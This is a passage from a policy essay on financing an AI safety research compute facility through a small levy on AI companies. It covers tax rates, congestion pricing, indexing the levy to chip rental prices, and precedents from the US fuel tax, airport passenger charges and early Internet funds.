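Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total roughly $740 billion, and $350 million is about 0.05% of that, or 47 cents for every $1,000. If the four companies split the $350 million in proportion to their plans, Amazon would pay $104 million, Alphabet $97 million, Microsoft $80 million and Meta $69 million.

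This base includes warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and it leaves out developers that mostly rent their compute. It also covers spending worldwide, so a country that hosts a tenth of the investment could reasonably charge only for that part, and would need a rate of almost 0.5% to raise the same amount.

A second estimate is based on electricity use. A bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That implies about 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a charge of 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise about $350 million. If an H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the 0.2-cent charge would add less than 0.3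 cents, or about 0.07%, to the $4 cost of an hour's use.

The rate needed for a charge on AI revenue depends on how broadly the law defines that revenue. Raising $350 million would take a 1% charge on $35 billion of sales, or a 0.1% charge on $350 billion. These rates are far below those under discussion for other purposes. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a charge of 10% of data centres' gross revenue, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). The draft from Senator Ron Wyden, who is about to become chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, leaves the rate undecided for now.

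### The case against taxing compute

Albrecht mainly objects that compute goes into almost everything, including drug discovery, weather forecasts and fraud detection, so taxing it makes all of these more expensive. The tax also discourages companies from building the data centres that would make AI cheaper. Because investors can put their money elsewhere, Albrecht expects much of the cost to fall on workers through lower wages. He even considers whether governments should subsidise compute, since other companies learn from each advance, although he distrusts arguments from side effects, whether for a tax or a subsidy.

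ITIF, an American technology think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that higher costs would slow the spread of AI, particularly to small firms, and that companies would build in countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates instead.

Bayesian Investor, a blogger who supports a temporary compute tax in case AI causes a budget crisis, admits that the tax would be inefficient. In response to the concern that data centres would relocate, he says that moving them takes years and that some have to be near their users to respond quickly. Political pressure may also make moving abroad less attractive. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that President Trump has threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that do so, though he gave no details.

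The size of the levy matters more than any of these replies. Albrecht himself mentions that the economic loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate. A common approximation is:

loss = ½ × elasticity × rate² × base

Elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If it is 1, a 10% tax on $740 billion of investment raises about $74 billion and causes a loss of $3.7 billion, or five cents for each dollar raised. A levy that raises $350 million from the same base causes a loss of about $83,000. If the elasticity were 10, the loss would still be under $1 million.

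The approximation assumes no other tax on the same spending. If companies already paid a 10% tax on it, the safety levy would cause a further loss of about $35 million by discouraging investments that were already bringing in tax revenue. That is only a tenth of what the levy would raise, but the levy would do more harm if Congress passed one of the larger taxes first.

Relocation is hardly a concern at this rate either. The owner of a new $10 billion data centre would make a single payment of $4.7 million, and few companies would move a project of that size to save so little. A small country that needed a rate of 0.5% would have more reason to worry about relocation.

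Albrecht's other objection, that a compute tax would raise too little to matter, is serious for a tax meant to replace income tax or pay everyone a basic income, but not for one meant to raise $350 million.

His practical objections are stronger against a small levy than against a large one. He asks whether a law would count a GPU that renders a video game, or a phone that corrects spelling, and he expects every exemption to attract lobbyists. Answering such questions costs about the same whatever the tax rate. If measurement and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take a negligible share of a tax that raises $74 billion, but almost 6% of a levy that raises $350 million.

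A small levy should use a base that is cheap to measure, even if it is a little crude. This is a good reason to divide a fixed total among a few large companies rather than charge by the token. Each company's share could depend on what it spends on compute, bought or rented, as long as the rules don't count the same chips twice. Fixing the total in law, rather than the rate, also makes it harder for a later government to turn the levy into a large general tax without a new vote.

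### Whether expensive compute makes AI safer

Some people would like a compute tax because it slows AI down. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examined whether a higher price for compute would actually reduce the danger. In their model, companies race to build a powerful AI system. Each one buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. Two equations describe what the compute achieves:

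performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

A and B measure how productive the company is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. When the companies are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

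For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that doubling the compute multiplies performance by 1.41. If θ is 2, a company that doubles its compute for both purposes has 29% less safety, because the system's new abilities add more risk than the extra safety work removes. A higher price for compute then improves safety. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling increases safety by 19%, and a higher price does harm because companies cut back on safety work that was more than offsetting the added risk.

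Jensen and colleagues checked the result by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove it in general. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, so a government that raises the price of compute can't be sure that it is making AI safer.

A levy of 0.05% would barely change the price, so it would have little effect of this kind in either direction. Its benefit has to come from what the money buys. The example facility would provide compute that can be used only for safety, whereas a company in the model that gets cheaper compute can use all of it to try to win the race.

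Discounts also carry a risk in the model. Although a very large subsidy to one company makes a disaster unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can take more care, a modest one can make a disaster more likely by putting more pressure on the others. Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that discounts for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than changing prices alone. A safety levy could include such a discount, but the incentive would be weak, because waiving Amazon's whole share would save it $104 million in a year when it plans to invest $220 billion.

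### How much spending the risk could justify

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to estimate what it is worth to society to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. He starts from the roughly $10 million that American government agencies use as the value of one life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

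In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction over ten years if nobody spends anything to prevent it. He also assumes that half of that risk is avoidable and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. He gives no weight to people who are not yet born. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% of the runs it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

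However, the numbers in the main case are inconsistent. Jones values removing all the avoidable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. Yet the recommended spending, 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, totals more than a year and a half of GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk in the model. The March 2025 version seems to mix up its units, measuring the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods. If both are measured in years, the optimal spending in the main case is zero, unless spending a year's GDP would remove more than about 80% of the avoidable risk instead of the assumed half. The estimate that 1% of GDP is justified is therefore not a safe basis for a budget.

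The same method can still show what the example facility would have to achieve. Valued at $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the facility would repay a year's cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one in ten million. With the effectiveness that Jones assumes, $350 million would buy less than half of that reduction, so safety compute would have to do two or three times better per dollar. This is quite possible, because the first few hundred million dollars should go to the most useful work, but nobody has measured it. The calculation also leaves out people in other countries and every harm short of extinction. Including them would make the facility easier to justify.

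Jones ends by asking, "Should we tax GPUs and use the revenue to fund safety research?" but doesn't answer. His estimate doesn't settle the question, because a government that wants to spend more on safety could also raise the money through general taxation. The argument for charging AI companies is that they create the risk and other people bear most of it.

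## Setting the charge so that it pays for capacity

All the rates above are calculated to pay for a facility of 10,000 chips. Economists who study crowded roads found a way to set the size and the charge together. In 1962 Herbert Mohring and Mitchell Harwitz showed that, under certain conditions, the toll that makes the best use of a road of the best size raises exactly what the road costs. This result is only partly true of safety compute. If it were fully true, funders could use the revenue to set the budget instead of arguing about it. The cases where it fails affect who should pay.

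### Why the best toll pays for the best road

A congestion charge is a price for the delay that one user causes others. A researcher who adds a job to a busy computer waits for her own result and also makes other people wait longer for theirs, but she has no reason to consider their wait unless she has to pay for it.

Suppose that V jobs arrive each hour at a facility with capacity K. Delay costs the owner of each job b × V/K, so it depends only on how full the facility is. Each unit of capacity costs r an hour. The total cost per hour is then:

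total cost = delay + capacity = bV²/K + rK

More capacity reduces the delay but costs money. The best K is the one where an extra unit saves exactly as much delay as it costs:

bV²/K² = r, which gives K = V × √(b/r)

With 1,000 jobs an hour, b = 4 and r = 1, the best capacity is 2,000. The facility is half full, and delay costs each user 4 × 0.5 = 2.

One more job raises the total cost of delay by 2bV/K. Its owner already bears bV/K of this by waiting, so the charge should be the remaining bV/K, which is also 2. A thousand jobs at 2 each bring in 2,000, which equals the cost of 2,000 units of capacity at 1 each.

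Revenue equals the cost of capacity for any values of V, b and r. Multiplying both sides of the condition for the best K by K gives bV²/K = rK, where the left side is the revenue (V jobs, each charged bV/K) and the right side is the cost of the capacity. Delay doesn't have to rise in a straight line. If it costs each user D(V/K), where D is any smooth, rising function, the charge is (V/K) × D′(V/K) and the same step works. Revenue and cost match as long as delay depends only on V/K and each unit of capacity costs the same.

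The facility's accounts show whether it is the wrong size. With a capacity of 1,000 and the same number of jobs, the right charge would be 4, and the facility would take in 4,000 while costing 1,000. With a capacity of 4,000, it would charge 1 and take in a quarter of its costs. MacKie-Mason and Varian (1994), in *Pricing Congestible Network Resources*, proved for computer networks that expansion is worthwhile exactly when revenue from the congestion charge exceeds the amount of capacity multiplied by its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Developments To-Date for a Benefits Measurement Framework* gives the same test for roads. An operator who charges the right price can therefore find the right size by trial and error.

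### A queue in which the charge falls short

Jobs don't arrive evenly, and this breaks the first condition. The simplest model of a queue, called M/M/1, has one machine, random arrivals and jobs of random length. If the machine can handle K jobs an hour and V arrive, a job takes 1/(K − V) hours on average from arrival to completion. Delay therefore depends on the spare capacity, K − V, and no longer on the ratio of V to K. With 100 arrivals an hour and a capacity of 120, the average time is three minutes. If both numbers double, the machine is as full as before, but the average time falls to a minute and a half.

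Suppose a facility receives V jobs an hour and has capacity K, an hour's delay costs 4 per job, and a unit of capacity costs 1. The total cost is 4V/(K − V) + K, which is lowest when K = V + √(4V). For 100 jobs an hour, the best capacity is 120. The best charge per job equals the cost of the delay that an extra job causes the others, which is 4V/(K − V)², or 1. The facility therefore takes in 100 and spends 120. The share of the capacity's cost that the charge recovers equals the fraction of the capacity in use, here 83%.

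The missing 20 is exactly the users' delay cost, since 100 jobs each wait a twentieth of an hour at a cost of 4 an hour. Mendelson (1985), in *Pricing Computer Services*, proved that this holds for a much wider class of queues when capacity has a constant unit cost. At the best price and size, a computing centre's costs equal its revenue plus its users' delay costs. The delay brings the centre no money, so a manager told to break even would have to raise the price, which would drive away work that the machines could have done. Mendelson therefore thought that a well-run centre should report a deficit.

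With 10,000 jobs an hour, the best capacity is 10,200, and the deficit shrinks to about 2%. Pooling helps because spare capacity grows only with the square root of the number of jobs, as random busy moments partly cancel out when there are many jobs. A hundred separate facilities with 100 jobs an hour each would need 12,000 units of capacity in total, and waiting would cost their users 2,000. One shared facility would need 15% less capacity and cut the cost of waiting to 200.

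A real facility would gain less than this. In the model, the pooled machine is one very fast computer that finishes every job sooner, but a real facility has many chips that run jobs side by side at the old speed. Demand also peaks before releases, and these peaks don't cancel out when they come at the same time.

In this queue, the best charge equals the cost of one more unit of capacity. This makes the charge easier to set, because an operator can find that cost on a supplier's invoice, while nobody knows exactly what an hour's delay costs a researcher. *Pricing Computer Services Under Alternative Control Structures*, which extends this line of work, found that charging the marginal cost of capacity is often the best policy. It does better than prices that have to recover all costs or prices that maximise the computing centre's profit. A profit-maximising centre does especially badly. In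 one of Mendelson's examples, it builds a quarter of the best capacity for any given level of utilisation.

### Other reasons for a gap

Part of a facility's cost doesn't depend on its size. If $50 million of the example facility's $350 million went on security, management and other items that would cost the same with half the chips, the best charge would recover at most $300 million. The charge can instead recover more than the full cost if a large buyer pushes up the price of what it buys. *Economies of Scale and Self-Financing Rules with Noncompetitive Factor Markets* (Small, 1996) gives an example in which an authority that pays more per acre the more land it needs ends up with revenue 7% above its costs. The same would apply to chips if Musk is right that large, well-connected blocks are getting scarcer.

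The result also assumes many small users. Verhoef (2017), in *Cost recovery of congested infrastructure under market power*, points out that it does not hold when a few powerful companies use the facility, as airlines do at a busy airport. One reason is that a big user already takes into account the delay it causes to its own jobs. Suppose four developers each submit a quarter of the 1,000 jobs in the first example. Each should pay only for the three-quarters of the delay it causes that falls on the others, so the charge drops from 2 to 1.50 and the facility collects 1,500 towards a cost of 2,000.

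Overly simple prices cause smaller errors. Van den Berg (2024), in *Self-financing roads under coarse tolling and preference heterogeneity*, studied roads where drivers value their time differently but pay a flat toll or one that changes only in steps. The roads typically lost between 0% and 10% of their cost, and making them break even did very little harm.

Verhoef and Mohring (2007, *Self-Financing Roads*) similarly found that forcing a road to balance its budget caused surprisingly small losses when the shortfall came from economies of scale. Confusing the annual cost of capital with the money spent on construction caused much larger losses. If a facility bought $300 million of machines that lasted five years, users should pay about $60 million a year plus interest. A charge set to recover the whole $300 million in the first year would be about five times too high, at a time when the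 machines were new and had the most spare capacity.

### Peak prices and fixed fees

University computing centres in the 1960s mostly set their hourly rates by dividing their costs by the hours they sold. Smidt (1968), in *Flexible Pricing of Computer Services*, objected that this makes computing expensive when machines are idle and cheap when there is a queue. In his example, a facility would have to charge $8 an hour in a year when it sold half its time and $4 in a year when it sold all of it.

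Under peak pricing, the price when chips are free should cover only the costs a job adds, such as electricity, because the job delays nobody. When the facility is full, the price should rise until the users who can wait decide to do so. The self-financing result still holds when the price varies in this way. *A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles* (2025) derives it for a toll that changes continuously through the rush hour.

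Peak prices can also show that a facility is too big. Suppose the example facility is full for ten weeks a year, before major releases, and has spare capacity the rest of the year. Those ten weeks contain 16.8 million GPU-hours. If charges for those hours had to cover the whole $350 million, the peak price would be about $21 an hour, almost twice the rental price of a B300 in late November. Users with money would rent elsewhere, and the operator would do better to keep fewer chips and rent extra ones for the peak, unless rental prices jump at the same time.

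A two-part tariff is a fixed fee plus a price for use. The usage price can then stay at the level that manages the queue, while the fixed fee covers the shortfall in the budget. In the small queue above, ten member organisations could each pay a fixed 2 an hour, plus 1 for every job, and cover the full 120. The fixed fee has to be low enough, or vary enough between members, that small groups don't leave.

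A fixed fee alone is simpler, but it gives nobody a reason to avoid the busy weeks. As a result, the people whose time is most valuable may leave, and a few heavy users who don't mind waiting may take over. MacKie-Mason and Varian call this a "Yogi Berra" equilibrium, after the baseball player's remark that a place was so crowded nobody went there any more. At a safety facility, the first to leave would be evaluators with a release date to meet.

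In the early 1990s, institutions paid a yearly fee for their Internet connection and nothing for the traffic they sent. The American government had paid for its main network, which cost about $11.5 million to run in 1993, and was about to hand the job to private companies. MacKie-Mason and Varian's *Pricing the Internet* (1993) proposed an auction instead. Every packet, the small unit in which data travels, would carry a bid, and a crowded network would admit the packets with the highest bids. Each sender would pay the highest rejected bid, or nothing if there was room for every packet. If there were room for three packets and the bids were 9, 7, 5 and 2, the first three would get through and pay 2 each. Since a successful bidder's own bid never sets the price, nobody gains by bidding less than the packet is worth.

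The Internet never adopted the idea. It would have required changing the standard packet format. The main network was also already carrying more than a billion packets a day, so MacKie-Mason and Varian suggested billing from a sample of perhaps one in a thousand. Their colleagues also disliked the thought of prices that changed by the minute. Accounting would be much easier at a computing facility, which runs far fewer and larger jobs and has to record them anyway, but the bids would be a problem.

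### When the people in the queue cannot pay

A congestion price works because the people who cause the queue also pay for it, and the amount they are willing to pay shows what a shorter queue is worth. Safety researchers cause the queue at a safety facility, but what they can pay depends on the size of their grants, which may have little to do with how much their work is worth to the public.

At $4 an hour, one of the Alignment Project's £1 million grants would buy around 340,000 GPU-hours, less than 5% of what a set of interpretability tools for a single frontier model might need. A facility that charged everyone the full price would eliminate its queue by pricing out such projects. It might look well run, with short waits and a balanced budget, even though developers testing their own products used most of the chips. If revenue then fell, the test for expansion would be a reason to shrink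 the facility.

The theory predicts that free access leads to overcrowding. Mendelson compared a computer at Dartmouth College, which members could use without paying at the time, with a similar system at MIT. Dartmouth's machine did about 30% more processing, but its average delay was roughly two and a half times as long. This is weak evidence, because the two universities may have differed in other ways.

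MacKie-Mason and Varian faced a similar objection, that poorer users would lose access if the Internet were priced. They wanted to keep the price and give those users vouchers, just as food stamps help people buy food without making it free. They argued that a price of zero gives the largest subsidies to the wrong users and no guidance on where to expand.

Research credits apply this to compute. The funder gives each group a budget of credits to spend on time at the facility, at prices that rise in busy weeks. Suppose a GPU-hour costs one credit normally and three before a major release. A group with 300,000 credits can have 300,000 hours in quiet weeks or 100,000 in busy ones, so it has good reason to move anything that can wait. It also has to choose between its own projects. Credits therefore keep the price signal about timing and about which work a group values most. (How many credits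 each group should get is a separate problem.)

Credits don't show how big the facility should be. The funder decides how many credits exist, so a high price in credits may only mean that it issued too many. Mendelson mentions the "funny money" budgets of research computing centres as one reason why pricing is hard there. If credits buy nothing else and expire in December, groups will run low-value jobs that month rather than let the credits lapse. The funder can recover some of the lost information by letting groups save credits or exchange a few for cash at a discount. If a group gives up 10,000 GPU-hours, which cost the funder $40,000, for $20,000 towards a salary, the funder learns that the group valued those hours at less than half their cost.

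A levy on commercial compute raises money without excluding anyone from the facility, but it keeps even less of the price signal. A levy of 0.05% is too small to change what developers do, and its revenue doesn't reflect the length of the queue. If developers doubled their investment, a percentage levy would raise twice as much whether or not safety researchers needed more chips. The self-financing result doesn't apply to a levy, because the companies that pay it aren't the ones waiting to use the facility.

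A facility can use both a levy and credits, with the levy paying its suppliers and the credits rationing its time. Developers that bring in their own commercial models should still pay cash, at the peak price in busy weeks. The operator can apply the original test to that work, adding capacity if the developers' congestion payments exceed the cost of the capacity they use. For the rest of the work, somebody has to review the size of the levy.

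### Reviewing the rate

A levy fixed in dollars buys less computing capacity when chips become more expensive, just as the American fuel tax, fixed in cents per gallon, now pays for less road than it used to. Between January and October 2026, rental prices rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A budget set in January would therefore have rented 74% as many H100s in October, 45% as many B200s and 38% as many H200s.

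The levy's total should therefore follow an index of rental prices for the chips the facility uses, weighted by its spending on each kind. One supplier's price list would be a poor index. The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported. A levy tied to that list would have risen 17% because of one company's decision.

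Broader indexes measure different things. CF Benchmarks, which publishes an H100 index based on on-demand prices, acknowledges that the market has no widely established reference price. A facility on long contracts doesn't pay on-demand prices. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a mixture of posted prices and surveys of contracts, which is closer to what such a facility pays. In mid-October, the actual H100 rental prices and advertised rates reported by EconoTimes differed by 79 cents an hour, or $69 million a year for the example facility. The law should name the index, or at least the kind of price it has to measure, because otherwise switching indexes later would be an easy way to change the levy without a vote.

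Futures could protect a facility against some of the risk. CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, announced in August that it planned to launch futures on 5 October based on H100 and B200 rental prices, subject to regulatory review. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, and CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* lists contracts up to 36 months ahead. If prices rise, the holder receives money rather than chips. The example facility would need 120,000 contracts to cover a year, which may be far more than a new market can supply. Even a market with little trading, though, would give the funder a forecast of next year's price.

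The total needs adjusting for prices only once a year, because most of the chips will be on contracts and only the contracts due for renewal need the increase. If contract prices rise 30% and a third of the contracts expire, the levy has to rise 10%, from $350 million to $385 million, to keep the same number of chips. Peak prices in credits, by contrast, can change every week. The number of chips should be reviewed separately every two years or so, since an index keeps the amount of compute constant and doesn't measure whether researchers need more.

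A reserve covers the extra cost between a price rise and the next adjustment to the charge. If a third of the contracts came up for renewal just after prices had risen by 120%, as the price of the B200 did in 2026, the facility would need an extra $140 million that year. That is nearly five months' spending, so five months is a sensible target for the reserve.

The operator also needs to know which signs should change what. A reasonable set of rules, with illustrative limits for the reserve, would be:

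| What the operator sees | What should change |
|---|---|
| Long queues in most weeks, few idle chips | More chips at the next capacity review, and a higher levy to pay for them |
| Long queues before releases, idle chips at other times | Higher peak prices in credits, same levy |
| Long queues and idle chips in the same weeks | Staffing, model access or scheduling, same levy |
| Short queues and many idle chips all year | Fewer chips when contracts expire, then a lower levy |
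| Reserve below three months' spending | Higher levy, same number of chips |
| Reserve above seven months' spending | Lower levy, same number of chips |

Idle chips alone do not justify cuts. In Mendelson's examples, the best utilisation was about 75% for a system running jobs in batches and 38% for one where people waited for an answer. The operator should therefore set separate limits on waiting time for different kinds of work, perhaps two days for an evaluation before a release and two weeks for interpretability. The queue should include only jobs for which a group has already committed credits. Otherwise, groups will book time they may never use, and the levy will rise to pay for it.

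## Earmarked charges that expanded roads, airports, networks and research

The United States has paid for roads, airports, computer networks and energy research with charges earmarked for each purpose. The oldest has no rule for adjusting its rate, and after 70 years it covers about 60% of the spending it is meant to fund. The others had different problems, some of which could also affect a levy for safety compute.

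### The fuel tax and the interstate highways

In 1956 Congress set up the Highway Trust Fund to pay for a national motorway network, the Interstate Highway System. The fund is an account in the federal budget that receives taxes on fuel, lorries and tyres and spends the money on transport. About 85% of its highway revenue comes from petrol and diesel. Congress set the petrol tax at 3 cents a gallon in 1956 and raised it to 4 cents in 1959, 9 in 1982, 14 in 1990 and 18.3 in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Highway Trust Fund’s Highway Account* (2025). (The usual figure of 18.4 cents includes 0.1 cent for a separate fund that cleans up leaking underground fuel tanks.)

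States build the roads, and the federal government reimburses them for up to 90% of the cost of most Interstate projects. Before the 1950s, it usually paid half the cost of a highway. At 90%, a state could get a $100 million road for $10 million, which was a strong reason to build. The Interstate network is now more than 46,000 miles long.

Collecting the fuel tax costs less than one cent per dollar raised. About 850 refiners, distributors and other suppliers pay it, then pass it on to drivers in the pump price. A tax on miles driven could cost 5 to 13 cents per dollar to collect, because the government would have to deal with every vehicle owner. The fuel tax is only a rough charge for using a road, though, since a gallon is taxed the same on an empty road as in a traffic jam.

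Until 2000 the revenue roughly covered the fund's highway spending. Spending has exceeded revenue every year since, mainly because Congress has not raised the rate since 1993. The Congressional Research Service calculates that by 2023 the tax had lost about 73% of its purchasing power, measured by the prices governments pay for investment. To buy as much road as it did in 1993, it would have to be about 68 cents a gallon. The Tax Policy Center, a research group, puts the inflation-adjusted rate at only about 37 cents, presumably because it uses general inflation. Tying the tax to consumer prices in 1993 would therefore have avoided less than half of the loss. A compute levy that follows chip rental prices would not lose purchasing power in this way.

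Growth in driving has also slowed. The number of miles Americans drove rose by 3.8% a year between 1957 and 1988, but by only 1.4% a year between 1989 and 2022. Cars also use less fuel per mile. At the present fuel tax rate, drivers would pay 1.4 cents a mile in a car with the 1975 average fuel economy of 13.1 miles per gallon, but pay 0.7 cents in one with the 2023 average of 27.1. A levy per GPU-hour would similarly raise less per unit of computation as chips got faster. Drivers of electric cars pay no fuel tax, but these cars made up only about 1.2% of passenger vehicles in 2023, so they explain very little of the shortfall so far.

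Congress has filled the gap with other money. Reuters' *House GOP Eyes EV Fees to Fund Highway Repairs* (2026) puts the transfers from general revenue since 2008 at more than $275 billion, including $118 billion from the 2021 infrastructure law. The Congressional Research Service's list of transfers adds up to the same total, but $3.7 billion of it came from another earmarked fund, the one for leaking fuel tanks.

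The Highway Trust Fund collected $44.2 billion in taxes in fiscal 2025 and spent $74.8 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Highway Trust Fund Accounts* (2026). The office expects the fund's public transport account to run out of money in 2027 and its highway account in 2028. By 2036 the two accounts would be short by a total of about $318 billion.

Such forecasts can change quickly. In January 2025 the office expected highway revenue to fall to $34.3 billion by 2035. Its June 2026 forecast for the same year is $46.1 billion, about a third higher. Between the two forecasts, the Trump administration discouraged electric cars, for example by repealing a $7,500 tax credit, which probably explains part of the change.

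A House bill would charge owners of electric cars $130 a year and owners of hybrids $35. Federal fuel tax on the average petrol car comes to $88 a year, according to an electric-car advocacy group cited by Reuters. The new fees would raise less than $3 billion in the first five years, and the bill doesn't require any of that money to go into the trust fund, Roll Call's *CBO* (2026) reported. The House never voted on the bill. Land Line, in *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026), expects Congress to extend the existing law again when it expires on 11 December.

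Revenue from the fuel tax has not always been reserved for roads. In 1982 legislators from cities agreed to raise the tax from 4 to 9 cents a gallon only after securing one cent of the increase for public transport. The 1993 increase went entirely to reducing the federal deficit until October 1997, when the trust fund began to receive it, according to the Federal Highway Administration's history, *The Highway Trust Fund*.

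Still, the earmark may have helped to protect the tax. In May 2026, when petrol cost $4.52 a gallon, President Trump called for suspending the tax, although it made up only 4% of the price. A suspension requires an act of Congress, and would interrupt a tax that raises more than $23 billion a year, according to AP's *Trump says he’ll move to suspend federal gasoline tax* (2026). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, objected that it would leave a big hole in the trust fund. In September, conservative members of the House tried and failed to get a vote on a suspension, according to Roll Call's *Gas tax holiday bill on ice despite House rule fracas* (2026). Several states have suspended their own fuel taxes, but Congress has never suspended the federal one, according to Lotz's *How states are tackling midterm pump pain* (2026).

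Congress probably keeps rescuing the fund because every state receives highway money and nearly every voter uses the roads. A facility for AI safety researchers would have far fewer supporters. If its levy lost three-quarters of its value, its operators would be unwise to count on a transfer from general revenue.

### Passenger charges at airports

Congress banned local charges on air passengers in 1973 and allowed them again in 1990, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *House Hearing Examines Airport Perspectives*. The 1990 law let airports charge $1, $2 or $3 for each passenger who boards a plane. In 2000 Congress raised the maximum to $4.50, where it remains. A passenger pays the charge on at most two flights in each direction, or at most $18 for a round trip.

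An airport that wants to levy this passenger facility charge first chooses its projects and applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A project can qualify by improving capacity, safety or security, reducing noise, or increasing competition between airlines, according to Billings Logan International Airport's *Passenger Facility Charges*. The FAA approves how much the airport may collect and for how long. Airlines then add the charge to their tickets, keep a small fee for handling it and send the rest to the airport.

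By April 2025 the FAA had approved 2,975 applications in full or in part and rejected six. Counting only those rejections understates its influence, because it also refused many individual projects within applications, and many airports changed their plans after talking to the FAA or the airlines (FAA, 2025).

The passenger facility charge raised $85 million in 1992 and $3.85 billion in 2025, with a total of $79.4 billion over the whole period, according to the FAA's *Key Passenger Facility Charge Statistics* (2026). Together with federal grants, it has recently supplied about half of airports' money for capital projects, according to the Reason Foundation's *Modernizing the passenger facility charge to improve aviation*. The grants mostly pay for runways and other airfield work, while the charge can also pay for terminals and transport to the airport.

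Airports may also use the charge to repay debt, so they can build before they have collected the money. An airport with 10 million boarding passengers a year can raise nearly $45 million annually, enough to repay a loan of about $690 million over 30 years at 5% interest. The FAA has approved $140 billion of collections, about $60 billion more than airports had received by the end of 2025. Airports therefore already have permission to spend the next 15 years' revenue, at the current rate of about $4 billion a year.

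Borrowing against the charge is risky because revenue depends on how many people fly. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, revenue fell by 53%, from $3.63 billion to $1.69 billion, and it didn't pass its old peak until 2024. Airports still had to repay their loans. A safety levy with a fixed total would bring in the same amount even in a bad year.

Of the 371 airports that collect the charge, 365 already take the full $4.50, so nearly all of them would probably charge more if they could. Airports say this maximum has lost more than half its purchasing power since 2000, which would make it worth less than $2.25 in 2000 dollars, below the $3 limit it replaced. In 2025 the airports' trade association started a new campaign to raise the maximum, citing a large gap between the upgrades airports need and the money available, according to Aviation Week's *ACI-NA Meeting With DOT To Push PFC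 Increase*.

Airlines have fought every increase since 2000. Their lobbying group called the charge a tax on families and denied that airports were short of money, according to The Hill's *Airports blame airlines for aviation funding standstill* (2015). Airlines may also have a commercial reason to oppose increases, because new gates make room for competitors.

Some conservatives argue that the cap does no harm, since revenue has doubled since 2000 and has grown faster than inflation and passenger numbers combined. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Conservative Criticisms of Passenger Facility Charge Again Miss Mark* accepts the figures but replies that the critics ignore how airports are allowed to use each kind of revenue. Starting the comparison in 2000 also makes the critics' case look stronger. Revenue rose from $1.56 billion that year to $2.84 billion in 2007, and much of that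 increase presumably came from airports raising the charge from $3 to $4.50. Over the next 18 years revenue rose by only 35%, while consumer prices rose by more than half. The charge does buy less than it used to, as airports say, but that doesn't prove that they need every project they would like to build.

### Two funds on the early Internet

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for the Internet's early main network, NSFNET. In 1990 Advanced Network and Services (ANS), a new non-profit backed by IBM and the telephone company MCI, took over running it. ANS could also sell capacity to businesses, which had to pay at least the full average cost of their connections and traffic. ANS was supposed to put any surplus into an infrastructure pool to improve the network for researchers and teachers.

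The pool seems to have received almost nothing. In a post titled *A Report of the Resource Allocation Committee*, Cook (1993), a critic of the deal, gave an unofficial estimate he had heard that the pool held less than $200,000 after three years. Over that period, the NSF had paid about $30 million for ANS to run the network.

The design made a poor result likely, because a surplus is what remains after costs, and a company has a lot of control over both its costs and its prices. ANS also had commercial competitors, which limited what it could charge. A safety levy on AI developers' profits would have the same defect, because a developer that spends all its income on new data centres has no profit to share.

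The second fund received a fixed share of a registration fee and raised far more than the first. In 1993 the company Network Solutions began registering Internet domain names, such as those ending in .com, and the NSF paid its costs. Demand from businesses grew so fast that a review panel recommended charging them. From September 1995 a new name cost $100 for the first two years. Network Solutions kept 70% of the fee and put 30% into the Internet Intellectual Infrastructure Fund, according to the government's Supreme Court brief (Waxman, Ogden and colleagues, in *Thomas v. Network Solutions, Inc*).

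The fund was for the "preservation and enhancement" of the Internet's intellectual infrastructure, a phrase broad enough to cover almost any spending. Network Solutions was supposed to work out how Internet users would help decide how to spend the money. Within two years the fund had grown to $35 million, including interest, according to Patience of Tech Monitor. Congress then told the NSF to take $23 million of it for the Next Generation Internet, a federal programme of fast links between universities.

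In October 1997 a group of people and companies that had registered names sued. They argued that the 30% was a tax, which only Congress can impose, and that Congress had never approved it. The case moved quickly:

- **February 1998:** The district court froze the fund before the NSF had spent any of the $23 million.
- **March 1998:** The NSF stopped collecting the 30%, and the price of a new name fell from $100 to $70.
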